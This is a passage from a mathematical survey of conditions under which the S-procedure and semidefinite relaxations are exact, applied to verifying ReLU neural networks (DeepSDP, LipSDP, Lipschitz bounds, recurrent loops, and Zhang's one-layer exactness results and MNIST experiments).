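Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of A, and let s be the dimension of the space spanned by the bᵢ. The dimension condition is that the eigenspace of λ has dimension at least s + 1. This condition makes the upper image convex, so the S-procedure loses nothing if the Slater condition also holds.

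The proof compares f with a convex function. Assume that λ is negative, since otherwise f is convex already, and define

> k(x) = f(x) + λ(α − |x − x₀|²).

The quadratic part of k has the matrix A − λI ⪰ 0, so k is convex. It is at most f inside the ball and equals f on the sphere. The dimension condition gives an eigenvector v for λ that is orthogonal to every bᵢ. Along v, k is linear with slope (a + 2λx₀)'v, and we can choose the sign of v to make this slope nonpositive. If a minimiser of k lies inside the ball, moving it along v until it reaches the sphere does not raise k or change any bᵢ'x. This gives a minimiser of k on the sphere, where k = f, so f and k have the same minimum. The Slater condition gives multipliers for the convex problem, and adding −λ to the ball's multiplier gives multipliers for f.

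The first section contained an example that fails the condition, in which x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 imply x − x² ≥ 0. The eigenspace has dimension 1 there, but s + 1 = 2. The best bound that the S-procedure can prove is −1, from x − x² + 1 = (1 − x²) + x. Adding a second variable gives the problem

> minimise x − x² − y² subject to x² + y² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.

Now the eigenspace for −1 is the whole plane, so the condition holds. The same multipliers work, because x − x² − y² + 1 = (1 − x² − y²) + x. The bound −1 is now exact, since the objective equals −1 at (0, 1).

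The proof needs only one suitable v, not a large eigenspace. In their January 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues accordingly weaken the dimension condition in two steps. First, they require only a nonzero eigenvector v for λ that is orthogonal to all the bᵢ. For f = −x₁² + x₂ on the unit disc with x₂ ≤ 0, the vector (1, 0) qualifies, although the eigenspace has only dimension 1. Second, since moving along v may also lower bᵢ'x, it is enough that

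> Av = λv, (a + 2λx₀)'v ≤ 0, and bᵢ'v ≤ 0 for every i.

In the failing example, the objective requires v to be negative and the constraint x ≥ 0 requires it to be positive. Replacing this constraint with x ≤ 0 removes the conflict. The minimum is then −2, at x = −1, and the proof is x − x² + 2 = (3/2)(1 − x²) + ½(x + 1)². The weaker condition depends on the linear part of the objective, but if the dimension condition holds for A, it covers every a.

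Nguyen and colleagues also allow other convex quadratic constraints if they have no curvature along v and do not increase in that direction. For example, a second constraint |Cx − c|² ≤ 1 is allowed only if Cv = 0. For this two-ball problem, their condition corrects one that Bomze, Jeyakumar and Li published in 2018.

All these conditions require the region defined by the linear inequalities to be unbounded in the direction v. A box given by linear inequalities therefore never satisfies them. Yet the S-procedure can handle a box centred at the origin if each pair of bounds −1 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 is written as the single constraint xⱼ² ≤ 1, since these constraints are diagonal. For example, 1 − x₁x₂ ≥ 0 on the box because

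> 1 − x₁x₂ = ½(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²) + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

With the four linear inequalities instead, no multipliers exist, because weighted sums of linear functions cannot change the indefinite quadratic part −x₁x₂.

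## Whether the known conditions hold for the constraints of a layered network

Quadratic constraints can describe a neural network exactly, so in principle the S-procedure can prove statements about everything the network does, such as that no small change to an image alters the network's label for it. These proofs need at least one quadratic constraint per neuron, but each known condition either covers only one or two neurons or severely restricts the network.

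### Encoding the network

Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum v = w'x + b of the network's inputs, where the weights w and the bias b are fixed numbers. It then outputs z = ReLU(v) = max(0, v). Neurons in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) describes each ReLU by

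> z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v.

The equality leaves only z = 0 and z = v, and the two inequalities pick the larger. The full description also contains the linear equations that define each v, and constraints on the input. A ball of allowed inputs needs one constraint, ρ² − |x − x̂|² ≥ 0, and a box needs one for each input coordinate, (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0. The search for multipliers for these constraints is known as DeepSDP, and Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) write it out in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*.

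A network with n inputs and d hidden layers of h neurons has N = dh neurons, which contribute N quadratic equalities and 2N linear inequalities. Once the layer equations have removed the v's, n + N variables remain. One can also add a constraint for each pair of neurons, because they apply the same function:

> (z₁ − z₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (z₁ − z₂)) ≥ 0.

| Network | Variables | ReLU equalities | Linear inequalities | Pairs |
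|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 1 neuron | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 inputs, 1 layer of 2 neurons | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 784 inputs, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 1,084 | 300 | 600 | 44,850 |

For the largest of these networks, with a ball of inputs and no pair constraints, the rank count guarantees that the relaxation has an optimal solution of rank at most 41, but the relaxation is exact only if it has an optimal solution of rank one.

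The Slater condition fails for networks of any size. Since z and z − v are both nonnegative, their product cannot be negative, so the equality z(z − v) = 0 is equivalent to z(v − z) ≥ 0, the form Zhang (2020) uses in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. But if z > 0 and z > v, then z(v − z) is negative, so no point satisfies all three inequalities strictly.

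The relaxation can satisfy the Slater condition because it requires the constraints to hold only on average. If the points (v, z) = (4, 2) and (−4, 0) each have weight 1/2, the averages of z, z − v and z(v − z) are 1, 1 and 2, all positive. One can build such averages layer by layer for a whole network, as long as every neuron has a nonzero weight. Multipliers therefore exist whenever the relaxation has no counterexample, but theorems that assume the Slater condition for the original constraints do not apply to this encoding.

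### Slope constraints

A second encoding has no linear terms. It compares two inputs to the same network and records only the changes. If a neuron's weighted sum changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, so

> Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

The biases cancel, so the slope constraints are quadratic forms without constants. They satisfy the Slater condition, for example with Δz = Δv/2 and Δv ≠ 0 at every neuron. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives the general version for activation functions with slope between α and β, using one nonnegative multiplier per neuron.

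Slope constraints are suited to bounding the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this with a method called LipSDP. The claim to be proved, L²|Δx|² − |Δf|² ≥ 0, is a quadratic form in the changes, so LipSDP can use the S-procedure to find the smallest L for which multipliers exist.

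The pair constraint does not always hold for changes in the neurons' sums and outputs. If one neuron's sum goes from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0, both sums change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. The left side of the pair constraint is then 1·(0 − 1) = −1, which violates the constraint. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron, which avoids the counterexamples reported for a version with a full matrix of multipliers.

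### Layer equations and ReLU equalities

The layer equations are linear equalities, so eliminating them loses nothing at any depth.

A single ReLU equality is also harmless. The function z(z − v) takes both signs and has a quadratic part, so the S-lemma with equality applies to every objective. For one neuron and no input set, the S-procedure even stays lossless when we add the two linear inequalities. To see this, write y = z − v, so that z and y are the positive and negative parts of v and the constraints become

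> zy = 0, z ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Suppose the quadratic function f is nonnegative under these constraints. Where y = 0, the only remaining constraint is z ≥ 0, so the S-lemma gives a ν ≥ 0 that makes f − νz nonnegative on the whole subspace y = 0. Similarly, some η ≥ 0 makes f − ηy nonnegative on the subspace z = 0. The homogenised matrix of f − νz − ηy is therefore positive semidefinite if we delete the row and column of either z or y. These two conditions involve every entry except the one in position (z, y), which the multiplier of zy = 0 can set to any value. The graph of the other entries is chordal, so some value makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite.

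The argument fails when there is an input set, because a single multiplier for that set has to work both where y = 0 and where z = 0.

Two neurons are already too many. Suppose that v₁ and v₂ can vary independently. The outputs of two ReLUs are nonnegative, so

> z₁z₂ ≥ 0.

The S-procedure cannot prove this. The multipliers of the linear inequalities must be zero, because near the origin a linear term would outweigh all quadratic ones. This leaves a combination of z₁z₂, z₁y₁ and z₂y₂. It has no squared terms, so it cannot be positive semidefinite unless it is zero.

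The equalities z₁y₁ = 0 and z₂y₂ = 0 cause loss even without the linear inequalities. They have the same form as x₁x₃ = 0 and x₂x₄ = 0, the four-cycle that was lossy in the section on equalities. Their solution set consists of four planes in R⁴, one for each choice of which neurons have z = 0. It has codimension 2 and degree 4, one more than the minimal degree. Because the set is reducible, the criterion is 2-regularity, as Blekherman and colleagues showed. A general three-dimensional subspace meets the four planes in four lines, whose directions must be linearly dependent. So the set is not 2-regular, and the S-procedure is lossy.

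The same count applies to larger networks. N equalities allow 2ᴺ activation patterns, each of which gives a linear subspace of the homogenised variables. If these subspaces are all different, a general subspace of dimension N + 1 meets each of them in one line, so there are more lines than dimensions when N ≥ 2. *Lectures on Nonnegative Polynomials and Sums of Squares* (2021) describes 2-regularity as requiring every relation between the constraint functions to come from relations with linear coefficients. The functions z₁y₁ and z₂y₂ have no common factor, so their only relations are multiples of (z₂y₂)·z₁y₁ − (z₁y₁)·z₂y₂ = 0, whose coefficients are quadratic.

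### Adding every valid constraint

An obvious remedy is to add z₁z₂ ≥ 0 and the other products of nonnegative quantities to the list of constraints. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) determines all the quadratic forms in v and z that are nonnegative whenever z = ReLU(v), for a layer of n neurons. Once the signs of v₁, …, vₙ are fixed, v and z are linear functions of the absolute values |vᵢ|, which can be any nonnegative numbers. Substituting these functions turns a quadratic form in v and z into one in the |vᵢ|, with an n × n matrix. The original form is therefore valid exactly when this matrix is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, meaning that its quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors.

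Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that only the ReLU and its mirror image, min(v, 0), satisfy all these constraints. No set of quadratic forms can exclude the mirror image, since a form has the same value at (v, z) and (−v, −z).

With the complete set, the S-procedure loses nothing for an objective that is a quadratic form in v and z, but only because the set contains every such objective that is nonnegative. Deciding whether a form belongs to the set is therefore the same as solving the original problem. Copositivity is hard to check in general, and the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a standard relaxation of copositivity, with which the S-procedure is no longer guaranteed to lose nothing.

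They do the same for changes between two inputs, where there are 4ⁿ conditions. They conjectured that the slope constraints contained everything quadratic forms can express about these changes, but later found examples where the complete set gives better bounds.

### Two neurons and three forms

Two slope constraints and an objective make three quadratic forms without constants, as in Polyak's theorem, and the Slater condition holds. The following network shows that the S-procedure can still lose something:

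> f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x), with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2).

Depending on which neurons are active, the gradient of f is 0, w₁, w₂ or w₁ + w₂. The last three all have length 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1.

From here on, let x, v₁, v₂, z₁ and z₂ stand for changes, with vᵢ = wᵢ·x. The S-procedure works with

> F = L²|x|² − (z₁ + z₂)² and Gᵢ = zᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ).

A reflection of the plane exchanges w₁ and w₂, so averaging any pair of multipliers with its mirror image gives equal multipliers that work just as well. Call both of them 2t. The certificate requires

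> L²|x|² − (z₁ + z₂)² + 2t(z₁² + z₂²) − 2t·x·(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂) ≥ 0 for all x and z.

For fixed z, the minimum over x is at x = t(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂)/L². Since w₁·w₂ = −1/2, we have |z₁w₁ + z₂w₂|² = z₁² + z₂² − z₁z₂. With s = z₁ + z₂ and d = z₁ − z₂, this equals s²/4 + 3d²/4, and the minimum becomes

> (t − 1 − t²/(4L²))·s² + (t − 3t²/(4L²))·d².

Both coefficients must be nonnegative, so t > 1 and

> L² ≥ t²/(4(t − 1)) and L² ≥ 3t/4.

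Up to t = 2, the first bound falls as t grows, while the second always rises. They meet at t = 3/2, where both equal 9/8. The best bound that the S-procedure can prove is thus L = √(9/8), about 1.061, which is 6% too high. Multiplying out confirms the certificate:

> (9/8)|x|² − (z₁ + z₂)² − 3G₁ − 3G₂ = (9/8)·|x − (4/3)(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂)|².

Polyak's theorem does not help, because its hypothesis already implies that the multipliers exist. Suppose αF + β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ is positive definite. At z = 0 both Gᵢ vanish and F = L²|x|², so α > 0. At x = 0 with only z₁ nonzero, the combination equals −(α + β₁)z₁², so β₁ < −α < 0, and likewise β₂ < 0. Dividing by α gives F − τ₁G₁ − τ₂G₂ with positive τ₁ and τ₂, which is a certificate. The same argument works for slope constraints in a network of any depth. Taking only the input nonzero shows that α > 0, and taking only one neuron's output nonzero shows that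 the coefficient of that neuron's constraint is negative.

Hoang and Nguyen's condition for a convex upper image has the same difficulty. All constants are zero here, so their semidefinite condition holds exactly when multipliers exist. When 1 ≤ L² < 9/8, no multipliers exist and no point makes F negative while G₁ and G₂ are positive, so the upper image is not convex.

How much the S-procedure loses depends on the angle between the weight vectors. Keep both at length 1 and let w₁·w₂ = −c with 0 < c < 1. The same calculation gives

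| | True L² | Best provable L² |
|---|---|---|
| c ≤ 1/3 | 2(1 − c) | 2(1 − c) |
| 1/3 < c ≤ 1/2 | 2(1 − c) | (1 + c)²/(4c) |
| c > 1/2 | 1 | (1 + c)²/(4c) |

The S-procedure is exact for angles up to about 109.5°. The loss is largest at 120°, the angle in the example, and falls to zero as the angle approaches 180°.

### What complex inputs attain

For complex vectors, two constraints lose nothing, so some complex input must attain √(9/8). One such input is x = (1, i)/√2, which has length 1. It gives v₁ = 1/√2 and v₂ = ω/√2, where ω = (−1 + i√3)/2. The complex version of the slope constraint is Re(z̄ᵢvᵢ) ≥ |zᵢ|², and the values

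> z₁ = ((3 + i√3)/4)·v₁ and z₂ = ((3 − i√3)/4)·v₂

satisfy it with equality. Their sum has modulus 3/(2√2) = √(9/8).

A real slope constraint means that z = δv for some gain δ between 0 and 1. In the complex version, δ can be anywhere in the disc with diameter [0, 1], and the two gains above lie on the edge of this disc. Bounding L is therefore a robust-control problem with one uncertain gain per neuron, plus one full block that compares the output with the input. The two-neuron example has three blocks, the most for which D-scaling is exact for every complex matrix. Since the weights are real, two copies of the variable allow four constraints. So for up to four neurons, the S-procedure gives the exact bound for complex gains, although the network's own gains are real.

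In the real part, x = (1, 0)/√2 and the first neuron responds too weakly, so G₁ = 3/32. In the imaginary part, x = (0, 1)/√2 and the neuron has no input (v₁ = 0), yet its output is z₁ = √3/(4√2), so G₁ = −3/32. The negative value is allowed because only the sum of the two values has to be nonnegative, and here the sum is zero.

A further constraint can exclude this point. Real changes satisfy (v₁ + v₂)² ≥ 4z₁z₂, because z₁z₂ is at most v₁v₂ when v₁ and v₂ have the same sign, and is not positive otherwise. The complex point violates this inequality, since the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 3/4. Adding the inequality with weight 0.209, and weighting each slope constraint by 2.4, lowers the proven L² from 1.125 to 1.09. Vahedi Noori and colleagues derive another new inequality for changes, (v₁ − v₂)² + 2z₁z₂ ≥ 0, which is valid but does not help for this network. Its left side equals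 15/8 at the complex point, so the bound stays at √(9/8).

### Merging the constraints into one

Since the S-procedure is exact for one constraint, one might add up all the slope constraints and keep only the sum. The result is exact, but for a weaker constraint. In the two-neuron example, G₁ + G₂ ≥ 0 allows real changes that no ReLU network can produce. Take

> z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2 + √3 and x = (4/3)(z₁w₁ + z₂w₂).

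Then G₁ is about −2.15 and G₂ is about 2.15, so the merged constraint holds although the first neuron violates its own constraint. The ratio (z₁ + z₂)²/|x|² is exactly 9/8. The S-procedure therefore gives the true maximum under the merged constraint, which is larger than the maximum under the two separate constraints. No other weighting gives a tighter bound here, because the best multipliers for the separate constraints are equal.

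### Nonnegative weights and diagonal constraints

The sign condition allows any number of constraints, so it can apply to large networks. Suppose that we want the maximum of c'z, where z contains the last layer's outputs, over a ball of inputs with centre x̂. In the form required by the sign condition, the problem is to

> minimise −c'z subject to z² − z(w'x + b) ≤ 0 and −z ≤ 0 for each neuron, and |x|² − 2x̂'x + |x̂|² − ρ² ≤ 0,

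where in later layers the previous layer's outputs take the place of x. All products of different variables and all linear terms have nonpositive coefficients if the weights, the biases, x̂ and c are nonnegative. The remaining constraint, v − z ≤ 0, has the wrong signs, so we leave it out for the moment. The relaxation of the smaller problem is then exact at any depth.

Leaving out z ≥ v does not change the maximum. Without it, z can be anywhere between 0 and ReLU(v), but with nonnegative weights, raising a neuron's output never lowers c'z. The full relaxation includes z ≥ v, so its value lies between the true maximum and the value of the relaxation without that constraint. Those two values are equal, so the full relaxation is exact too.

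The square-root construction that proves exactness also shows why this result is of little use. It yields an optimal input with nonnegative entries, at which every weighted sum v is nonnegative and every ReLU returns its input unchanged. The network is linear there, with f(x) = a'x + β for some a ≥ 0, so the maximum is

> a'x̂ + β + ρ|a|,

which requires no semidefinite programming. The theorem does not cover the minimum of the same output, because the linear terms of the objective then have the wrong sign.

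Reversing the sign of an input coordinate widens the class slightly. All first-layer weights on that coordinate may be nonpositive if that coordinate of x̂ is also nonpositive. Trained networks usually mix positive and negative weights more freely than this allows.

For slope constraints, nonnegative weights also make the S-procedure exact, and the Lipschitz constant is then the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. The two-neuron example violates the sign condition because the edges between x₁, z₁ and z₂ form a triangle with one positive edge, which comes from the entry −1/2 of w₂. Rotating the input plane cannot make the example satisfy the condition, because two vectors with nonnegative entries cannot have a negative inner product.

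Slope constraints also have a diagonal form, because

> 4z(v − z) = v² − (2z − v)².

In a single hidden layer whose weighted sums can vary independently, all slope constraints are diagonal in the variables vᵢ and 2zᵢ − vᵢ. The S-procedure is then exact if the objective is block-signed in these variables. In the family with w₁·w₂ = −c, this condition guarantees exactness for c ≤ 1/7, but the S-procedure is actually exact up to c = 1/3. In a second layer, each v is a sum of several first-layer outputs, so the constraints are generally no longer all diagonal in the same coordinates. In the full ReLU encoding, the linear inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v violate the diagonal condition even in one layer.

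The theorem on a ball with linear inequalities does not apply to the full encoding either, because it permits no nonconvex constraints and z(z − v) ≤ 0 is nonconvex.

### Recurrent networks and feedback loops

A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back as inputs at the next time step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues model such a network as a linear system with state x(k), whose output v(k) passes through a layer of ReLUs and returns as the input z(k). The same description fits a layered network that controls a physical system. The stability proof uses x'Px as the energy-like quantity and the ReLU constraints as hypotheses. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) adds constraints that follow from ReLU(βv) = β·ReLU(v) for β ≥ 0.

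If such a loop runs without a time limit, the delay argument from robust control applies to sums over time. For each neuron, let the constraint be

> z(0)(v(0) − z(0)) + z(1)(v(1) − z(1)) + … ≥ 0.

The S-procedure is then lossless for any number of neurons. A bias is a constant signal, which has infinite energy, so with biases one measures all signals from an equilibrium. This turns the ReLU constraints into slope constraints.

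The S-procedure is lossless for the class of all operators that satisfy the summed constraints, which includes many operators besides the ReLU. For example, such an operator can map the input (2, 0) to the output (1, 1), because the two terms of the sum, 1 and −1, cancel. A ReLU would return 0 at the second step. When the search for multipliers fails, some operator in this class violates the claim or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, but the ReLU may still satisfy it.

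A loop with one neuron shows how large the difference can be. Let v(k + 1) = −c·z(k) with c > 0 and z(k) = ReLU(v(k)). If v(0) is positive, v(1) is negative, so z(1) = 0 and the loop stays at rest. If v(0) is negative, this happens one step earlier, so the loop is stable for every c. But the operator z = v also satisfies the summed constraint, and with it the loop becomes v(k + 1) = −c·v(k), which grows without bound if c > 1. So no test that uses only this constraint can prove stability for c > 1. Adding other quadratic forms in v(k) and z(k) at a single time step does not help, because z = v satisfies every such form that the ReLU satisfies.

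A constraint that links two time steps solves the problem. Since both outputs are nonnegative, z(k)z(k + 1) ≥ 0, and

> −z(k + 1)² = z(k + 1)(v(k + 1) − z(k + 1)) + c·z(k)z(k + 1).

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so z(k + 1) must be zero. This is the same product constraint as in the two-neuron layer, except that it relates one neuron to itself a step later.

Kim and Braatz (2015), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-time Lur'e Systems with Slope-restricted Odd Monotonic Nonlinearities*, also link successive steps, through slope constraints on the change from v(k) to v(k + 1). They combine these with an energy function that includes integrals of the nonlinearity. In one of their six examples, the largest gain for which they could prove stability rose from 0.037 to 19.2. In another, it rose only from 0.037 to 0.046. Their second theorem adds constraints for odd functions, which raises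 the 0.046 to 0.19, but the ReLU is not odd. They present the S-procedure as a sufficient test and do not claim that it is lossless.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Main hypothesis | Verdict for a ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear equalities | none | holds for all layer equations |
| One quadratic equality | the function takes both signs | holds for one neuron, even with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v, if there is no input set |
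| Several quadratic equalities | minimal degree or 2-regularity | fails from two neurons on |
| Three real forms | a definite combination | for two slope constraints, holds only if multipliers already exist |
| Complex variables | few constraints | exact for up to four slope constraints, but for complex inputs |
| Sign condition | suitable signs of all products and linear terms | holds at any depth for nonnegative networks, which are linear at the optimum |
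| Diagonal constraints | common coordinates and a block-signed objective | holds for slope constraints in some single layers; fails for the full encoding |
| Ball and linear inequalities | no nonconvex constraints | fails because of z(z − v) ≤ 0 |
| Infinite time | constraints summed over time | holds for all operators that satisfy the sums, not for the ReLU alone |

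## Exactness proved directly for small and one-layer networks

None of the general theorems covers a ReLU layer with freely mixed weights, but the relaxation can still be exact for a particular question about a particular network. Zhang found a way to decide this for one neuron, and for some questions about one hidden layer, by studying the relaxed problem directly. These results establish exactness rather than losslessness, so the relaxation may not be exact for another image or property.

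### Relaxed values as vectors

Take one neuron with input x and output z = ReLU(x). The positive semidefinite matrix that the relaxation uses for 1, x and z is a table of inner products of three vectors e, p and q, where e has length 1. The numbers e·p and e·q stand for x and z, while |p|², p·q and |q|² stand for x², xz and z². The ReLU constraints become

> e·q ≥ 0, e·q ≥ e·p and |q|² ≤ p·q.

If p and q are multiples of e, the matrix has rank one, and e·p and e·q satisfy the original constraints. The relaxation is weaker because it also lets p and q point in other directions. Their components along e are the actual variables, and their components along each perpendicular direction are another copy of those variables, with the constant 1 replaced by 0.

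To prove exactness, one therefore shows that the optimal vectors are all collinear with e. Only the input vectors need checking. Suppose p = xe. If x is negative, then |q|² ≤ x(e·q) ≤ 0, so q = 0. If x is nonnegative, then

> |q|² ≤ x(e·q) ≤ (e·q)² ≤ |q|²,

so all four quantities are equal and q = xe. The same argument carries collinearity from each layer of a network to the next.

Zhang calls a relaxation tight only if the rank-one solution is its only solution. Interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they usually miss a rank-one solution when other solutions exist, even though the relaxation and the original problem have the same optimal value.

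### The exact condition for one neuron

Zhang asks how far an input must move from a given value x̂ to bring the output within ρ of a target ẑ:

> minimise |x − x̂| subject to |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ.

Suppose ẑ > ρ and x̂ < ẑ − ρ. The nearest suitable input is then ẑ − ρ. In the relaxation, we look for the vector p nearest to x̂e for which some allowed q lies within ρ of ẑe.

For fixed p, the constraint |q|² ≤ p·q confines q to the ball that has the segment from 0 to p as a diameter. The other two constraints cut a cap off this ball. By computing the distance from ẑe to the cap, Zhang shows that a suitable q exists exactly when

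> e·p ≤ ẑ + ρ and |2ẑe − p| − |p| ≤ 2ρ.

Equality in the second condition describes one sheet of a hyperboloid, curved around the origin, with its tip at (ẑ − ρ)e. The vector p may lie anywhere outside the region that this sheet encloses, up to the height ẑ + ρ. The tip corresponds to the true solution, but if x̂e lies deep inside the region, the sides of the sheet are closer to it than the tip is. The tip is the nearest point as long as its distance from x̂e is at most the sheet's radius of curvature at the tip, (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ.

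For a positive target, the relaxation is therefore loose only if x̂ is negative and ρ lies between ẑ²/(ẑ − x̂) and ẑ. Zhang's theorem includes the lower end of this range among the loose cases, although the true and relaxed distances are equal there. For ρ ≥ ẑ there is no hyperboloid, and the relaxation is exact.

Let x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.75. The output must be at least 0.25, so the true distance is 1.25. The radius of curvature is only about 0.58, so the relaxation is loose. The relaxed distance is √1.3125, or about 1.146, which the S-procedure proves with the identity

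> (x + 1)² − 3(1 − ρ²) = 3(ρ² − (z − 1)²) + 6z(x − z) + (x + 1 − 3z)².

No multipliers can improve on this, because the vectors

> e = (1, 0), p = (−1/8, √35/8) and q = (7/24, √35/24)

satisfy all the relaxed constraints and attain the value. They correspond to two pairs (x, z) with weight 1/2 each, approximately (0.61, 0.54) and (−0.86, 0.05). Neither pair lies on the graph of the ReLU, but z(x − z) is positive for the first and negative for the second, and the two values cancel.

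For these values of x̂ and ẑ, the relaxed distance is √(3(1 − ρ²)) and the true distance is 2 − ρ when 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. The two are equal at ρ = 0.5. As ρ approaches 1, the relaxed distance falls to zero but the true distance falls only to 1, so the error is largest just below ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 the true distance also drops to zero, because the original input already meets the tolerance. The earlier result that the relaxation is exact for one neuron does not apply here, because the tolerance adds a constraint.

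### One hidden layer

For a layer with weight matrix W, the problem is to minimise |x − x̂| subject to |ReLU(Wx) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. Let ẑ_min be the smallest entry of the target, and let

> κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WW')⁻¹‖_∞,

where the last factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of (WW')⁻¹. Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if

> ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx̂ − ẑ is smaller in absolute value than ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

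It is also exact if x̂ already meets the tolerance, so that the distance is zero. The proof uses one hyperboloid for each neuron and finds multipliers that force all the perpendicular components of the input vectors to be zero.

The first condition requires every entry of the target to be positive, so it excludes targets with inactive neurons. WW' must also be invertible, which excludes layers with more neurons than inputs. Since κ is at least 1, the tolerance must be less than a quarter of the smallest target entry.

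The theorem is far from sharp. For the single neuron above, W = 1 and κ = 1, so it guarantees exactness only for ρ < 1/4, whereas the relaxation is exact up to 1/2. The two weight vectors at 120° from the previous section have κ = 3. With target (1, 1) and x̂ = 0, the theorem covers ρ < 1/8. But the S-procedure proves the true distance, 2 − √2·ρ, for every ρ up to 1/√2, using multipliers of 4 for each neuron's quadratic constraint and 2√2/ρ − 2 for the tolerance constraint. It is therefore exact for this problem, even though it overestimates the same layer's Lipschitz constant.

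### Why a second layer loosens the relaxation

Zhang explains the effect of depth with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as a single ReLU. In the relaxation, however, adding the second ReLU weakens the constraint on the first layer's output vector q. With one layer, q has to lie in the ball |q − ẑe| ≤ ρ, but with two it only has to satisfy the hyperboloid conditions that p satisfied before.

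To see what this costs, suppose that x̂ is negative, and fix an output vector q at an angle θ to e. The constraints p·q ≥ |q|² and e·p ≤ e·q then put the nearest allowed input vector at distance

> |q| + |x̂| cos θ

from x̂e. Turning q away from e lowers the second term. In the ball, this soon requires a longer q, but on the hyperboloid the length grows more slowly. For x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the shortest q at angle θ has length (1 − ρ²)/(ρ + cos θ), so the relaxed distance is the minimum of

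> (1 − ρ²)/(ρ + c) + c over 0 ≤ c ≤ 1, where c = cos θ.

At c = 1 this equals the true distance, 2 − ρ. Its slope there, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), is positive, so a slightly smaller c gives a lower value. The two-layer relaxation is therefore loose for every ρ between 0 and 1.

| Tolerance ρ | True distance | Relaxation, one ReLU | Relaxation, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.686 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.232 |
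| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 0.583 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.755 | 0.211 |

The two-layer relaxation can still be exact. With the same target and a negative x̂, the slope at c = 1 is |x̂| − (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), so the relaxation is exact if |x̂| is at most (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For x̂ = −0.5, this allows ρ up to 1/3, compared with 2/3 for one layer. For general multilayer networks, Zhang proves exactness only in the trivial case where the original input already meets the tolerance.

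### Experiments on digit classifiers

Zhang tested these predictions on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. One network had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and took images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. A larger convolutional network took the full 28 × 28 images and had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. For the first k layers of each network and a range of tolerances, he solved 1,000 problems, each to find how much one image must change for its output to come close to another image's. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest.

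The relaxation was generally exact for one layer and loose for more. For the convolutional network, the success rate was 100% with one layer and 0% with two or more. With one layer, failures were most likely at intermediate tolerances, as in the one-neuron case. The tests used the network's own outputs as targets, which favours exactness. Each problem took 5 to 20 minutes for the three-layer network and 15 to 60 minutes for the convolutional one.

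An attacker usually has no exact target and only needs to push one class's score above another's. For one neuron, this amounts to requiring z ≥ β for some β > 0. When x̂ is negative and β ≤ |x̂|, the relaxed distance is 2√(β|x̂|), while the true distance is β + |x̂|. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, these agree only if β = |x̂|. For x̂ = −1, the identity

> (x + 1)² = 4z + 4z(x − z) + (x + 1 − 2z)²

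gives the relaxed bound. With β = 1/4 it proves a distance of 1, which is worse than the 1.146 obtained with the target, although both constraints have the same true solution, x = 1/4.

A threshold is the limit of a target ball whose radius and distance both tend to infinity. Zhang used such balls to look for attacks on a network with one layer of 50 neurons. The relaxed distance matched the actual distance for ρ between 0.07 and 0.4 and for ρ above 60, but not for ρ between 0.4 and 60. Even in that range, the input recovered from the relaxed solution always caused the intended misclassification. A loose relaxation can therefore still produce a valid attack, though it doesn't prove that the attack is the smallest possible.

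### DeepSDP over a set of inputs

DeepSDP, the S-procedure test of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, works in the reverse direction, bounding the outputs for a fixed set of inputs. In an April 2025 paper, Azuma and colleagues study when its bounds on linear functions of the outputs are exact. They consider three cases, all with one hidden layer and without the constraints that link pairs of neurons. Adding those constraints preserves exactness, because they can only tighten the relaxation.

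The first case is one neuron, z = ReLU(x + b), whose input lies in an interval with centre x̂ and half-width r. The bound is exact if x̂ ≥ −b, that is, if the neuron is active or exactly at its threshold at the centre of the interval.

The proof fixes the output vector q and looks for the nearest input vector. Let b = 0. For every allowed p,

> (p − q)·(x̂e − q) = x̂·e·(p − q) − (p·q − |q|²) ≤ 0,

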